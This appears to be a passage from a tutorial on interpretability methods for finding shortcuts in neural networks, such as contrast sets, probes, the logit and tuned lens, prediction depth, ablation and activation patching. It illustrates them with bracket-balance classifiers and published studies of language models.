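One kind of edit changes the cue without changing the correct answer, such as swapping one actor's name for another's in a film review. If the output changes, the network was using the name. Another kind keeps the cue but changes the correct answer. For example, swapping the second and fourth brackets of `(())` gives `())(`, which has the same first bracket and the same counts but is unbalanced. A network that gives the same answer for both strings fails to account for their order. A contrast set is a collection of small edits that usually change the correct answer.

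Using matched pairs can also reduce the number of inputs needed. Only pairs in which the network gets exactly one of the two inputs right are evidence of a change in accuracy. If the edit made no difference, the network would be equally likely to get the original or the edited version right in each of these pairs, so the chance of it getting the same version right in all six of six pairs is $2/2^6$, about 3%. If the edit turns 10% of the answers from right to wrong and corrects none, 78 pairs give an 80% chance of finding at least six such pairs. That is 156 inputs, compared with nearly 400 for two separate groups.

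Editing inputs well requires some knowledge of the task. A careless edit can make a sentence ungrammatical, and the network may then respond to the bad grammar rather than the missing cue. Researchers can also inspect the network for ideas about which inputs to test, as they have done to build adversarial inputs for small sorting models.

### Sentence pairs that share their words

To test their suspicion about shared words, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. They tested three versions of the shortcut:

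- the hypothesis uses words from the premise in any order
- the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise
- the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause

For each version, they wrote five sentence templates on which the shortcut gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each. For instance, "The lawyer was advised by the actor" implies "The actor advised the lawyer", but "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors".

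Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, one of the best language models of the time, all did well on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, they were almost always right when the shortcut gave the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% when it gave the wrong one, where guessing would have scored 50%. BERT got 39% of the exceptions right when the premise joined two nouns with "and", but 0% of the pairs that swapped subject and object.

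McCoy and colleagues gave part of the test to people recruited online, to check whether the exceptions were simply harder sentences. These people scored 75% where the correct answer was "yes" and 77% where it was "no", so they found both kinds of sentence fairly hard, and about equally hard. Difficulty alone would not explain why the models did so much worse on one kind.

HANS has no pairs without shared words, so a model that answered "yes" to any short, template-like sentence would get the same scores as one that relied on shared words. The models didn't always answer "yes" on MNLI, but its sentences differ from those in HANS.

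The researchers also retrained the models with 30,000 extra pairs built like HANS, about 8% of the original training set. Most of the models then did very well on HANS, so their design had not prevented them from learning the distinction. But when the extra pairs included passive sentences only where the correct answer was "no", BERT got 0% right on the passive sentences where it was "yes". BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, which was to answer "no" whenever the sentence was passive. HANS is mainly of historical interest now, since its scores are for models from 2019 and earlier.

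*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) includes a test with the planted cue removed. It used questions that require several facts, and COCONUT, a method that trains a language model to reason in internal vectors instead of written steps. During training, the text accompanying each question contained a cue to the correct answer. The models scored almost 100% when the cue pointed to the right answer, 13% without the cue, and almost 0% when it pointed to a wrong answer. Models trained without the cue scored slightly above 60% whichever way it pointed. The drop to 13% suggests that the models had largely come to rely on the cue instead of being able to answer the questions. A test set with the same cue would not have revealed this.

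### Questions that need two facts

Language models can also take shortcuts on questions that require two facts, which researchers call hops. A model can complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" by identifying the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recalling his mother, which is the full computation. The shortcut is a direct association between the song and the mother's name, which a model could learn from texts that mention both.

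*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) looked for the full computation inside models that had to answer without writing out any steps. For some types of question, it found signs of this computation in more than 80% of prompts. On average, the evidence was substantial for the first hop but only moderate for the second. A later survey, *Opening the Black Box* (2026), gives more reason to take the shortcut seriously. It describes individual units in a network that link the first item to the last without going through the one in between.

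Researchers have since designed questions that models should not be able to answer using such associations. Yu, Xing and colleagues report in *Composition Collapse* (2026) that on one such set, success varied greatly with the type of entity involved, even when the models knew both facts.

Another way to exclude the shortcut is to invent the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 people, gave each a spouse with a city of birth, and trained four language models on these facts. For 450 of the people, the training data also included the two-hop question, "In which city was this person's spouse born?" The other 243 were used for testing. The models answered the single-fact questions well. They could usually solve the two-hop question when they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

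The same models often succeeded when one fact was invented and the other was real. They also succeeded when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. So the first result does not show that language models can't combine two facts internally. Balesni and colleagues warn that artificial set-ups can make a model seem less capable than it is, just as memorised answers can make it seem more capable.

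A model might also get a two-hop question wrong because it doesn't know one of the two facts needed. Yu and colleagues therefore scored a question only if the model had correctly answered a separate question about each fact and had given the same answer under several wordings. Asking each question only once would have let through many facts that the models didn't reliably know. The stricter check removed between 15% and 44% of the cases. Three models with almost equal factual knowledge failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the remaining two-hop questions.

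These percentages come from only 17, 25 and 19 questions. The gap between 0 failures out of 17 and 9 out of 19 would arise by chance about one time in a thousand, but the gap between 0 out of 17 and 3 out of 25 could easily be chance. The questions asked models to put events in order, and if each one offered just two options, a model that failed 47% of them was close to guessing.

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, used longer chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database. To block shortcuts, they removed every chain in which two non-adjacent items were directly linked in the database or a later item appeared in an earlier item's name. They also confirmed that each model could recall each fact. Three large open models answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions from memory, but at most 12% of questions with four or more hops.

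When the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 other chains of the same kind, the same models answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions correctly. They answered only 4% to 29% of six-hop questions correctly with invented names, and 36% to 71% with real names. Real names let a model draw on its memory of the facts, but they may also bring back associations that the filter missed, so the gain need not come from better reasoning.

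### Errors that have another cause

If a network fails where a shortcut would fail, it may still not be using that shortcut. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, give a clear example. They trained small transformers on a large set of invented facts, and used only some of these facts in two-hop training questions. They then sorted new two-hop questions into four groups according to whether each of the two facts had appeared in such a question before:

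| First fact seen in two-hop training | Second fact seen in two-hop training | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | perfect in the end |
| no | yes | clear improvement, later in training |
| yes | no | near chance |
| no | no | near chance |

The networks knew all the facts and could combine some of them, so the failures did not come from missing knowledge or a general inability to combine facts. Zhang and colleagues traced the failures to the upper layers, which had not learned to look up the remaining facts as a second step. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) also reports that models rarely combined facts about people in a held-out group, even when they got each fact right on its own.

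Input length is another common cause of lower accuracy. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on a very short two-hop question about birth years, with all the facts in the prompt, where guessing would score 33.3%. The largest transformers, with 8 billion parameters, scored about 50%, but they lost most of this advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of background text were added. The extra text didn't change the question or make any shortcut less reliable.

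Transformers trained to generate balanced strings with several types of bracket have similar trouble with long strings. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a two-layer transformer can predict these strings optimally at every length only if its attention meets a particular balance condition. Training that encouraged this balance made the networks better at longer strings. A network could therefore fail on long strings because its attention slightly violates this condition, even if it has no separate shortcut.

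A researcher can often separate the effect of length from that of a shortcut by adding long inputs on which the shortcut gives the right answer. Suppose a network accepts long strings that have equal counts but the wrong order. If it also accepts long balanced strings, the count check remains a good explanation. If it rejects many of them, something other than the count check must be causing those errors, because the count check would accept them all.

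### Shortcuts that cause no errors

Sound shortcuts are harder to detect this way because they never give a wrong answer. For example, two bracket networks might both have a working count check and a working ordering check, while one also has a first-bracket check. Both classify every string correctly, so their accuracy will be the same on any set of test strings.

The network's confidence might show whether it has a separate first-bracket check. If that check adds to the evidence for "unbalanced", the network should be more confident in that label for `)()(` than for `())(`. Both strings have equal counts and fail the ordering check, and they differ only in the order of the first two brackets. But a network without a first-bracket check could show the same difference. Reading from the left, the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones at one position in `())(` and at two in `)()(`, so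 an ordering check that adds evidence for each such position would also make the network more confident about `)()(`.

One can try to correct for this by comparing `())(` with `)(()`, which also has just one position where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. But that position is first instead of third, and the network may give early positions more weight. Any edit that changes the first bracket also changes the information the ordering check uses.

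## Finding the layer at which the answer becomes available

Two bracket classifiers that make no mistakes can still compute their answers differently, and the difference may show in their activations. One way to look for it is to use readouts, which predict the final answer from the activations at an inner layer. If readouts give the right answer for `)()(` two layers earlier than for `())(`, the network may have a quick check for strings that start with a closing bracket.

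### Four kinds of readout

A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a finished network's activations while the network's own weights stay fixed. For a bracket classifier, the probe at layer $\ell$ gives the probability of "unbalanced" as

$$p_\ell = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell)}},$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at one position. The researcher fits the weights $w_\ell$ and the constant $b_\ell$ separately for each layer. A probe can also predict something other than the answer, such as whether the first bracket is a closing one, so it can help to locate a single check.

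The logit lens needs no training. It applies the network's own output weights, $W_U$, to an inner layer, as if the network ended there:

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell.$$

Each layer only adds to the stream, so the change in this reading from one layer to the next is exactly what that layer contributed to the logits (again leaving out layer normalisation). In an example from Barez and colleagues, the input to a twelve-layer language model is "A B C A B". The token C enters the lens's top 20 candidates at layer 6 and reaches first place only at the final layer. The lens can miss an answer that an early layer already holds, because the output weights suit the final layer's format and may not pick up the answer in another form.

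The tuned lens corrects for this by fitting a translation for each layer. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the translation multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant. Training adjusts both to minimise the difference between the reading and the network's actual output, measured as the KL divergence between the two probability distributions. Facts often become readable at much earlier layers with the tuned lens than with the plain one.

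A nearest-neighbour readout classifies a new input at a given layer by finding the $k$ training inputs with the most similar activations there and taking a majority vote of their labels.

These methods differ in how much of the computation the readout can do by itself. A linear probe that receives the encoded symbols from every position in a bracket string can compute the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones before the network has done anything, because that difference is a weighted sum of the probe's inputs. At a special token at the start of the string, however, the residual stream is the same for every string until an attention head brings in information about the brackets, so a successful probe there shows that the network has at least moved some relevant information.

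### Prediction depth

In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021), Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur use nearest-neighbour readouts to give each input a single number, its prediction depth. They place readouts with $k = 30$ at the input (layer 0), after a series of layers, and at the final probabilities. Let $f_i(x)$ be the class that the readout at layer $i$ gives to input $x$, and let $\hat{y}(x)$ be the network's own final answer. The prediction depth is

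$$\mathrm{PD}(x) = \min\{\,l : f_i(x) = \hat{y}(x) \text{ for every } i \ge l\,\}.$$

An input's prediction depth is the earliest layer whose readout, along with every later readout, matches the network's answer. Because the definition uses the network's answer rather than the correct one, inputs that the network gets wrong also have a prediction depth. An input has none if the last readout differs from the network's answer, which happened for fewer than one input in 10,000.

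In this invented example, a six-layer bracket network labels both strings below "unbalanced". The table shows how many of each string's 30 nearest neighbours at each layer are unbalanced. A count of 16 or more means that most neighbours match the network's answer.

| String | Layer 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Prediction depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `)()(` | 14 | 27 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
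| `())(` | 12 | 18 | 11 | 13 | 22 | 29 | 30 | 4 |

The readout for `())(` is also right at layer 1, but this doesn't count because the readout changes at layer 2. Prediction depth also doesn't depend on how close the vote was, so a narrow majority of 16 counts as much as a unanimous vote.

The two labels need to be about equally common for this to work. With uniformly random strings, almost any 30 neighbours would be mostly unbalanced, so nearly every unbalanced string would have a prediction depth of 0, whatever the network computed.

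Baldock and colleagues measured prediction depth in three types of image classifier on four datasets. An input's depth was similar across types of network and training runs, and predictions with a low depth were more likely to be correct. Networks also tended to learn inputs with a low depth early in training, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.83 for one type of network. This fits the account of training in which checks that take little computation form first and quickly reduce the error on the inputs they cover.

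But prediction depth also depends on how the network learned. The researchers trained one network with a loss that doesn't reward confidence, and with very small, smooth steps. Its activations grouped the images by class only in the last layers, so many predictions had a high depth, even though an ordinarily trained network was given the same images. A high prediction depth is therefore weak evidence that an input needed a long computation.

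### From readouts to a plot for each input group

A single accuracy figure for each layer can hide a shortcut. Suppose a test set is half balanced bracket strings and half random unbalanced ones, all of length 40. A readout that detects only whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets gets every balanced string right and 88% of the unbalanced ones, for a total of 94%. It ignores the order of the brackets, so unbalanced strings with equal counts, such as `())(`, are always misclassified. The 94% could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the network has nearly finished by that layer.

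The following procedure guards against this:

1. Choose the position to read from, usually the one that the network's final output uses.
2. Choose what to predict. The network's own answer suits the question of when the output settles, while the correct answer shows whether a right answer was available before the network made an error. Separate probes can predict each check.
3. Fit the readouts on inputs from every group, with enough examples of the rare groups. A probe that has seen only random strings may itself learn to rely on the counts.
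4. Test the readouts on inputs that were not used to fit them, and plot accuracy by layer with a separate line for each group.
5. Fit the same readouts to an untrained copy of the network with random weights.
6. Repeat the whole procedure on networks with different initial weights and different orders of training examples.

Held-out inputs matter because a flexible readout can fit almost anything. When Baldock and colleagues tried logistic regression, a standard linear probe, on an image network, it separated all the training images by class after the first layer. The network had hardly begun to process the images by then, so this result reflects the number of weights in the probe more than it reflects the network. This was one reason they chose nearest neighbours instead.

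Running the probe on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the answer can be read without any learned computation. Random weights still mix the input into thousands of numbers, and a probe can often extract useful information from them, so only the improvement over this baseline is evidence of what training added.

A first-bracket check could make the line for `)()(` rise before the line for `())(`, but so could an ordering check alone, just as either could produce a difference in confidence. Probes for each check can help by showing whether information about the first bracket reaches the output position at a different layer from information about the order.

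### Early readings as a warning sign

In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) propose using prediction depth to detect unreliable shortcuts. They argue that a spurious feature harms a model only if it is easier for that model to learn than the feature the task requires. When it is easier, many inputs should have a suspiciously low prediction depth.

They tested the first part of this on pairs of images, one above the other, where each image perfectly predicted the label during training. The lower image was an item of clothing, with an average prediction depth of 3.9. When the upper image was a handwritten digit, with a depth of 2.2, blanking it out reduced the network's accuracy to 51%, about chance. When the upper image was a harder photograph, with a depth of 6.8, accuracy stayed at 99% without it. This agrees with what Shah and colleagues found about simple features,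 and adds a way to measure which feature is simpler for a given network.

In another test, the location of a white patch on images of Japanese characters indicated the class. The average prediction depth was about 1 with the patch and 5 without it. The network trained with the patch scored about 8% on the original images, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

The most realistic case involved chest X-rays and pneumothorax, in which air around a lung makes it collapse. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, so a drain in the picture is a clue to the diagnosis. Prediction depths peaked at layers 4 and 40 of a 121-layer network, and both peaks were visible after one pass through the training data. Heat maps showed that the early layers responded to drains and other irrelevant marks.

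The researchers then compared sick patients with and without drains against the same healthy patients. The network gave the sick patient the higher score in 94% of pairs when the sick patient had a drain, and in 74% when they didn't. Patients with drains may also differ in other ways, such as how severe their condition is, so this gap alone doesn't prove that the network used the drain, but together with the heat maps it is good evidence that it did.

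An early peak doesn't show whether a shortcut is sound or unreliable. It is suspicious in X-rays because radiologists find the diagnosis hard. But a sound check on bracket strings should produce an early peak, since a single symbol can determine the answer.

### Answers that appear early and then change

An early readout can also be right when the network's final answer is wrong. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, studied this by attaching six small classifiers to the inner layers of each image classification network. For a case study, they froze the original weights and trained only the attached classifiers, so the network's own predictions stayed the same. They call it overthinking when an inner classifier already gets an input right. Overthinking wastes computation if the final answer is also right, and is destructive if it is wrong.

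The network in the case study chose among 200 classes and was right on 59% of test images. The first inner classifier, after about 15% of the computation, was right on 24%. On 16% of test images, the network was wrong but at least one inner classifier was right. Across all the networks and datasets, such images accounted for up to about half of the errors.

These figures probably overstate how often a network reaches the right answer and then loses it. They count an image if any of six predictions was right, and predictions that switch between several plausible classes will sometimes be right by chance. Kaya and colleagues found that the correct inner predictions in these cases had an average confidence of only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions. The problem is worse with two classes, since six independent random guesses would include at least one right answer 98%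 of the time. For brackets, a better measure would count only cases where the readout is right and confident over several consecutive layers.

Baldock and colleagues report an even larger effect for 100 selected images. The full network was right on 25% of them, while a nearest-neighbour readout at layer 4 was right on 98%. But they selected the images partly by how early the network settled on their labels when it had trained on them. That information doesn't exist for a new image, so the result doesn't mean that reading out at layer 4 would improve a classifier in general. Language models can show a similar decline. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) cites 2023 research in which the logit lens's accuracy peaked at middle layers and then fell when the prompt contained misleading examples.

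A shortcut can also take effect late. Kaya and colleagues examined a network deliberately trained to answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of an image. On images with the square, the fourth inner classifier still gave the right answer 87% of the time. The fifth was right on 76%, the sixth on 38%, and the final output on 12%. By contrast, Murali and colleagues' white patch, a similarly simple feature, gave a prediction depth of about 1. The difference may be that their patch was in every training image and always useful, while the square had to override an answer the network had already formed from the rest of the image.

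### A cheap count that narrows the options

Some checks that take little computation only narrow down the answer. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found such a check in language models they trained to follow a sequence of rearrangements. Given three or five objects and up to 100 rearrangements, the models had to output the order of the objects after each one.

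Any rearrangement can be made by a series of swaps between two objects, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is odd or even. To find the parity of the final order, the model only needs to count the odd rearrangements and check whether the total is odd, which is much like comparing bracket counts. Parity rules out half of the possible orders, leaving three out of six for three objects and 60 out of 120 for five. The model still needs a fuller computation to choose among the rest.

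The researchers fitted one probe for the final order and one for its parity at every layer, and tested them on new sequences. The models fell into two types. In both, the share of final orders that the probe could read grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected from the pairwise combining that Liu and colleagues described, which doubles the length covered at each layer. In one type, parity was also readable from fairly early layers, well before the final order. Early attention heads in these models focused on the odd rearrangements, as a parity count requires, and interventions on the activations agreed with the probe results.

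In the other type, a linear probe could read the parity only at the final layer or not at all. But the order itself was readable, and the order determines the parity, so the information was present in a form that a linear probe for parity couldn't extract. A failed readout therefore doesn't show that the information is missing.

The models that computed parity first usually did worse on long sequences, where they still got the parity right after they had started to get the order wrong. Models with the same design could end up as different types when only the order of the training data changed. Training a model to predict parity before training it on the full task made it more likely to become the parity-first type.

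### How language models use their depth

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) applies the tuned lens to language models and describes a pattern it calls "guess-then-refine". *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* summarises this kind of account: early layers favour words that are common in general, and later layers use the context to correct these guesses.

The lens itself could produce part of this pattern. If an early layer contained no information about the next word, the tuned lens would still have to output some probabilities, and its training would push it towards the model's average output, which is mostly common words. To show that the early layers really make a prediction, one would need to change the early reading and check whether the later layers change as a result.

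There is also evidence that the top-ranked word often stops changing before the last layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports that the remaining layers adjust the gap between this word and the alternatives, and that the second- and third-ranked words tend to settle in turn. The model's confidence can therefore still change after its answer has settled. Other recent research surveyed in both papers suggests that deeper models use their extra layers mainly for small adjustments, not for more complex computation. If so, the layer at which an answer becomes readable in a large model is a poor measure of how many steps it took to compute.

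The lens's reading at a single layer can also be misleading. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked word.

### Readable information that the network may not use

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested directly whether a network uses the information that can be read from it. Their networks had two layers with one attention head each, and predicted the next symbol in balanced strings with 20 types of bracket rather than classifying whole strings. To close a bracket correctly, the network must find the most recent unclosed bracket (the top of the stack) and match its type.

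The researchers looked for three quantities:

- the depth, which is the number of brackets still open
- the distance between two brackets in the nested structure
- the top of the stack

Probes recovered depth moderately well, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true values, and distance less well, with a correlation of 0.35. A probe perfectly identified the type of bracket at the top of the stack. The attention weights also showed the top of the stack, since the second layer's head put about 98% of its attention on the matching bracket.

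They then removed the directions in the residual stream that the probes had used. Removing the two main directions for distance left accuracy unchanged, while removing two random directions lowered it by 20 percentage points on average. Removing the depth directions also had almost no effect. But when they blocked the head's attention to the matching bracket, accuracy on brackets at least ten symbols apart fell by 97 points. Blocking attention to a randomly chosen symbol lowered it by only 1.4 points.

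Removing the readable direction from the stream did much less damage than blocking attention, even for the top of the stack, which the network clearly needs. The information a probe finds can thus be a copy that matters little for the output, while the network uses the same information elsewhere.

The network may still use depth or distance. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the numbers that determine where the second head attends, its attention to the matching bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points, so these directions do seem to help the head find the right bracket. The probes used activations from after the final layer. If the researchers removed the directions there too, that removal came too late to affect where the head attended.

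The number of directions removed also matters. With 16 directions for distance removed instead of two, accuracy fell by 32 points on average, though the drop varied widely. The depth probe was also far from perfect, so removing what it found may have left other information about depth in place.

One of the networks found the matching bracket in its first layer instead of its second, with similar accuracy. The researchers saw the same kind of variation in small networks trained to match a verb to its subject. In three of four networks, blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance, while the fourth also used the first layer. These tasks all depend on finding one earlier symbol, which favours a single attention link. Results for a task that combines several pieces of information might depend more on what the probes can detect.

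### Answers available midway through written reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A researcher can take a readout over tokens instead of layers by stopping this text at different points, asking for an answer each time, and plotting accuracy against the number of tokens written.

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, cut off the reasoning of several models at different lengths and measured their accuracy. On 500 exam questions with up to ten options each, Qwen3-14B was right on 50.4% without any reasoning, 60.0% after at most 512 tokens, 70.8% after at most 2,048, 76.6% after at most 8,192, and 76.8% when allowed to finish. Runs that finished before the limit kept their own answers. In a separate set of runs on these questions, the median length of the reasoning was 1,083 tokens, so 512 tokens was about halfway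 through a typical run.

The written reasoning contributed to these answers, since replacing it with reasoning about a different question lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points. But half of the answers were right without any reasoning, so a correct answer halfway through the reasoning may have been available from the start.

Carlon and colleagues stress that such a readout measures which answer is available, not when the model decided. Asking for an answer forces the model to choose, even if it would otherwise have gone on to consider another option. Its early wrong answers were often confident too, so high confidence doesn't show that it had finished. If the answer is the same after 500 more tokens, those tokens may have been unnecessary, or they may have included a check that would have changed the answer if it had failed.

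## Testing by intervention whether the shortcut is used

A readout can show that a network has information about the first bracket, but a researcher has to change that information to learn whether the output depends on it. In an intervention, the network processes a string as usual up to some component, the researcher overwrites that component's activation, and the later layers continue from the altered state. The resulting change in the output measures how much the output depends on the information, provided the overwritten activation carried nothing else.

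### Ablation

Ablation overwrites a component's output with a value unrelated to the current input. For example, suppose an attention head writes +1 to the residual stream when a string starts with an opening bracket and −1 when it starts with a closing one, and 75% of the test strings start with an opening bracket. Researchers commonly choose among three replacements:

- Zero ablation writes 0.
- Mean ablation writes the head's average output over the test strings, which is 0.5.
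- Resample ablation writes the head's output on another string chosen at random, so +1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise.

No string makes this head write 0 or 0.5, so the later layers never received those values in training and may respond unpredictably. Partly for this reason, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer to use activations from other inputs as replacements. But a head that compares the bracket counts does write 0 whenever they are equal, so zero ablation gives the later layers the same signal as a string that passed the count check.

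The choice of replacement values can decide the result. Conmy and colleagues built a program, ACDC, that works backwards from a network's output and deletes every connection whose value can be replaced with hardly any change to the output. On two tiny transformers that ran known algorithms, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly when the replacement values were zeros, but did poorly when they were activations from other inputs.

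Resampling also needs several draws, because a string that starts with a closing bracket has a 25% chance of getting the same value back. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that the effects of single draws on a language model varied widely, and they used 15 alternative prompts.

If ablating a component breaks a behaviour, the behaviour depended on something in that component's output on the tested inputs. The result doesn't show which part of the output mattered, because ablation removes all of it.

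### Activation patching in two directions

Activation patching is more specific, because it changes only what differs between two chosen inputs. In an example from *PatchLens*, a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run uses the Colosseum prompt, with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark.

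The other prompt determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that copying activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate components that represent the prompt's language. Both versions name the same landmark, so patching a component that only identifies the landmark would have no effect.

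Patching can go in either direction. Researchers call the run that shows the behaviour of interest the clean run, and the other one the corrupted run.

- Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, the activation was sufficient to restore it.
- Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the clean activation was necessary to maintain it.

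The two directions can give different answers about the same component. Suppose that a behaviour depends on two components, A and B, and that both are in their clean state in one run and their corrupted state in the other:

| Experiment | Behaviour needs A and B | Behaviour needs A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Noising A alone | breaks it | no change |
| Denoising A alone | no change | restores it |

With AND, noising finds both components, while denoising either one alone has no effect because the other is still corrupted. With OR, the reverse is true. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that noising can't recover every part of an OR and denoising can't recover every part of an AND. Both can recover components whose contributions add up.

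Denoising one component can also restore the effects of earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in an MLP then combines the two words. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean value already reflects both words. Similarly, in a bracket network, copying the entire final residual stream at the output position would transfer the answer "unbalanced" whichever check had produced it, so testing a single check requires a narrower patch.

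### The three bracket checks as an OR

A string is unbalanced if it fails any of the three checks, so the verdict is a logical OR. Let $F_{\text{start}}$, $F_{\text{count}}$ and $F_{\text{order}}$ each be 1 if the network signals a failure of that check and 0 if it doesn't. In an ideal network, the output is "unbalanced" when

$$1-(1-F_{\text{start}})(1-F_{\text{count}})(1-F_{\text{order}}) = 1.$$

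Changing $F_{\text{start}}$ from 0 to 1 raises the left-hand side by $(1-F_{\text{count}})(1-F_{\text{order}})$. This is zero unless the string passes both of the other checks. The truth table shows what happens when a researcher sets the start signal to 0 or 1 and leaves the others alone:

| Start | Count | Order | Example | Normal output | Start set to 0 | Start set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
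| 0 | 0 | 0 | `(())` | balanced | balanced | unbalanced |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | `())(` | unbalanced | unbalanced | unbalanced |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | `((()` | unbalanced | unbalanced | unbalanced |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | `()))` | unbalanced | unbalanced | unbalanced |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | none | unbalanced | balanced | unbalanced |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | `)(()` | unbalanced | unbalanced | unbalanced |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | none | unbalanced | unbalanced | unbalanced |
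| 1 | 1 | 1 | `)))(` | unbalanced | unbalanced | unbalanced |

Removing the start signal changes the output in only one row. No string belongs to that row, because every string that starts with a closing bracket also fails the ordering check. A researcher who removed the signal and looked only at the network's answers would conclude that the signal does nothing.

The strings `)(()` and `(())` show the difference between the two directions. They have equal counts, and swapping the first and third brackets turns one into the other. If the researcher copies the start signal of `(())` into a run on `)(()`, the answer is still "unbalanced" because the ordering failure remains. Copying the start signal of `)(()` into a run on `(())` can change the answer to "unbalanced". *PatchLens* interprets an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information is elsewhere, but that inference fails in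 the first experiment.

Such a result can be evidence of sufficiency or necessity, depending on which answer is being explained. One failed check is enough for "unbalanced", while all three checks must pass for "balanced". The patch that changes the answer for `(())` shows that failing the start check is sufficient for "unbalanced" in that run, and also that passing it is necessary for "balanced".

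### Getting around the redundancy

One remedy is to patch the start signal into a run on a balanced string, as above. Another is to disable the other checks first. The string `)(()` already passes the count check, so only the ordering signal needs replacing, with the one from a run on `(())`. If the answer stays "unbalanced", the start signal is enough by itself to produce that answer, and replacing it too should change the answer to "balanced". If replacing the ordering signal alone changes the answer, the start signal was not enough.

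Both remedies leave the network with a start failure and no other failure. Each activation comes from a real string, but no string produces this combination, so training never directly tested the network's response to it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that ablations can create such impossible states and that networks may then behave erratically. The experiment still provides evidence about what the learned weights do with a start signal, but it doesn't reproduce the network's behaviour on any actual string.

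The network may use the start check even if removing it never changes an answer. McGrath and colleagues, addressing a similar question about language models, suggest using the theory of actual causality. In that theory, one thing can be a cause of another that would have happened anyway, provided the outcome depends on it once suitable other factors are held fixed. Here, if the answer depends on the start check once the ordering check is disabled, the start check can be a cause of the answer even though it is redundant.

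The logits can sometimes reveal a redundant signal without either remedy. Suppose the logit difference in favour of "unbalanced" is

$$z = -5 + 10\,(F_{\text{start}} + F_{\text{count}} + F_{\text{order}}).$$

For `)(()`, removing the start signal reduces $z$ from 15 to 5, but the probability of "unbalanced" falls only from almost 100% to 99.3%. For `(())`, adding the signal raises $z$ from −5 to 5 and the probability from 0.7% to 99.3%. The signal changes $z$ by 10 both times, but the change in probability depends heavily on the starting value of $z$. This is why Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the logit difference most.

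The logits don't help if an MLP caps the total so that two failures have the same effect as one. Removing the start signal from `)(()` then leaves $z$ unchanged, and one of the remedies is needed.

The start signal could instead add only 3 to $z$. Patching it into `(())` would then raise the probability of "unbalanced" from 0.7% to 12%, but the answer would still be "balanced". Such a signal makes the network more confident about strings that other checks reject, but is too weak to decide the answer.

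A change from "balanced" to "unbalanced" may also mean that the patch has damaged the run. The network might treat any unfamiliar state as a sign that something is wrong with the string. One can test for this by copying the same head's activation from different strings into a run on `(())`:

| Activation copied from | If the head signals the start check | If it signals the ordering check | If any disturbance gives "unbalanced" |
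|---|---|---|---|
| `)(()` | unbalanced | unbalanced | unbalanced |
| `())(` | balanced | unbalanced | unbalanced |
| `()()` | balanced | balanced | unbalanced |

An ordering head that responds only to very early failures could produce the same pattern as a start head, so it is worth adding longer strings that start with an opening bracket and first break the order at the third, fifth or seventh position.

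### Direct effects and path patching

When a researcher changes an activation, every later component that reads it can change too. Let $a$ be the original activation, $a'$ its replacement, and $m(a)$ everything the later components write when they receive $a$. The total effect on an output $y$ is

$$\mathrm{TE} = y(a', m(a')) - y(a, m(a)),$$

and the direct effect is

$$\mathrm{DE} = y(a', m(a)) - y(a, m(a)).$$

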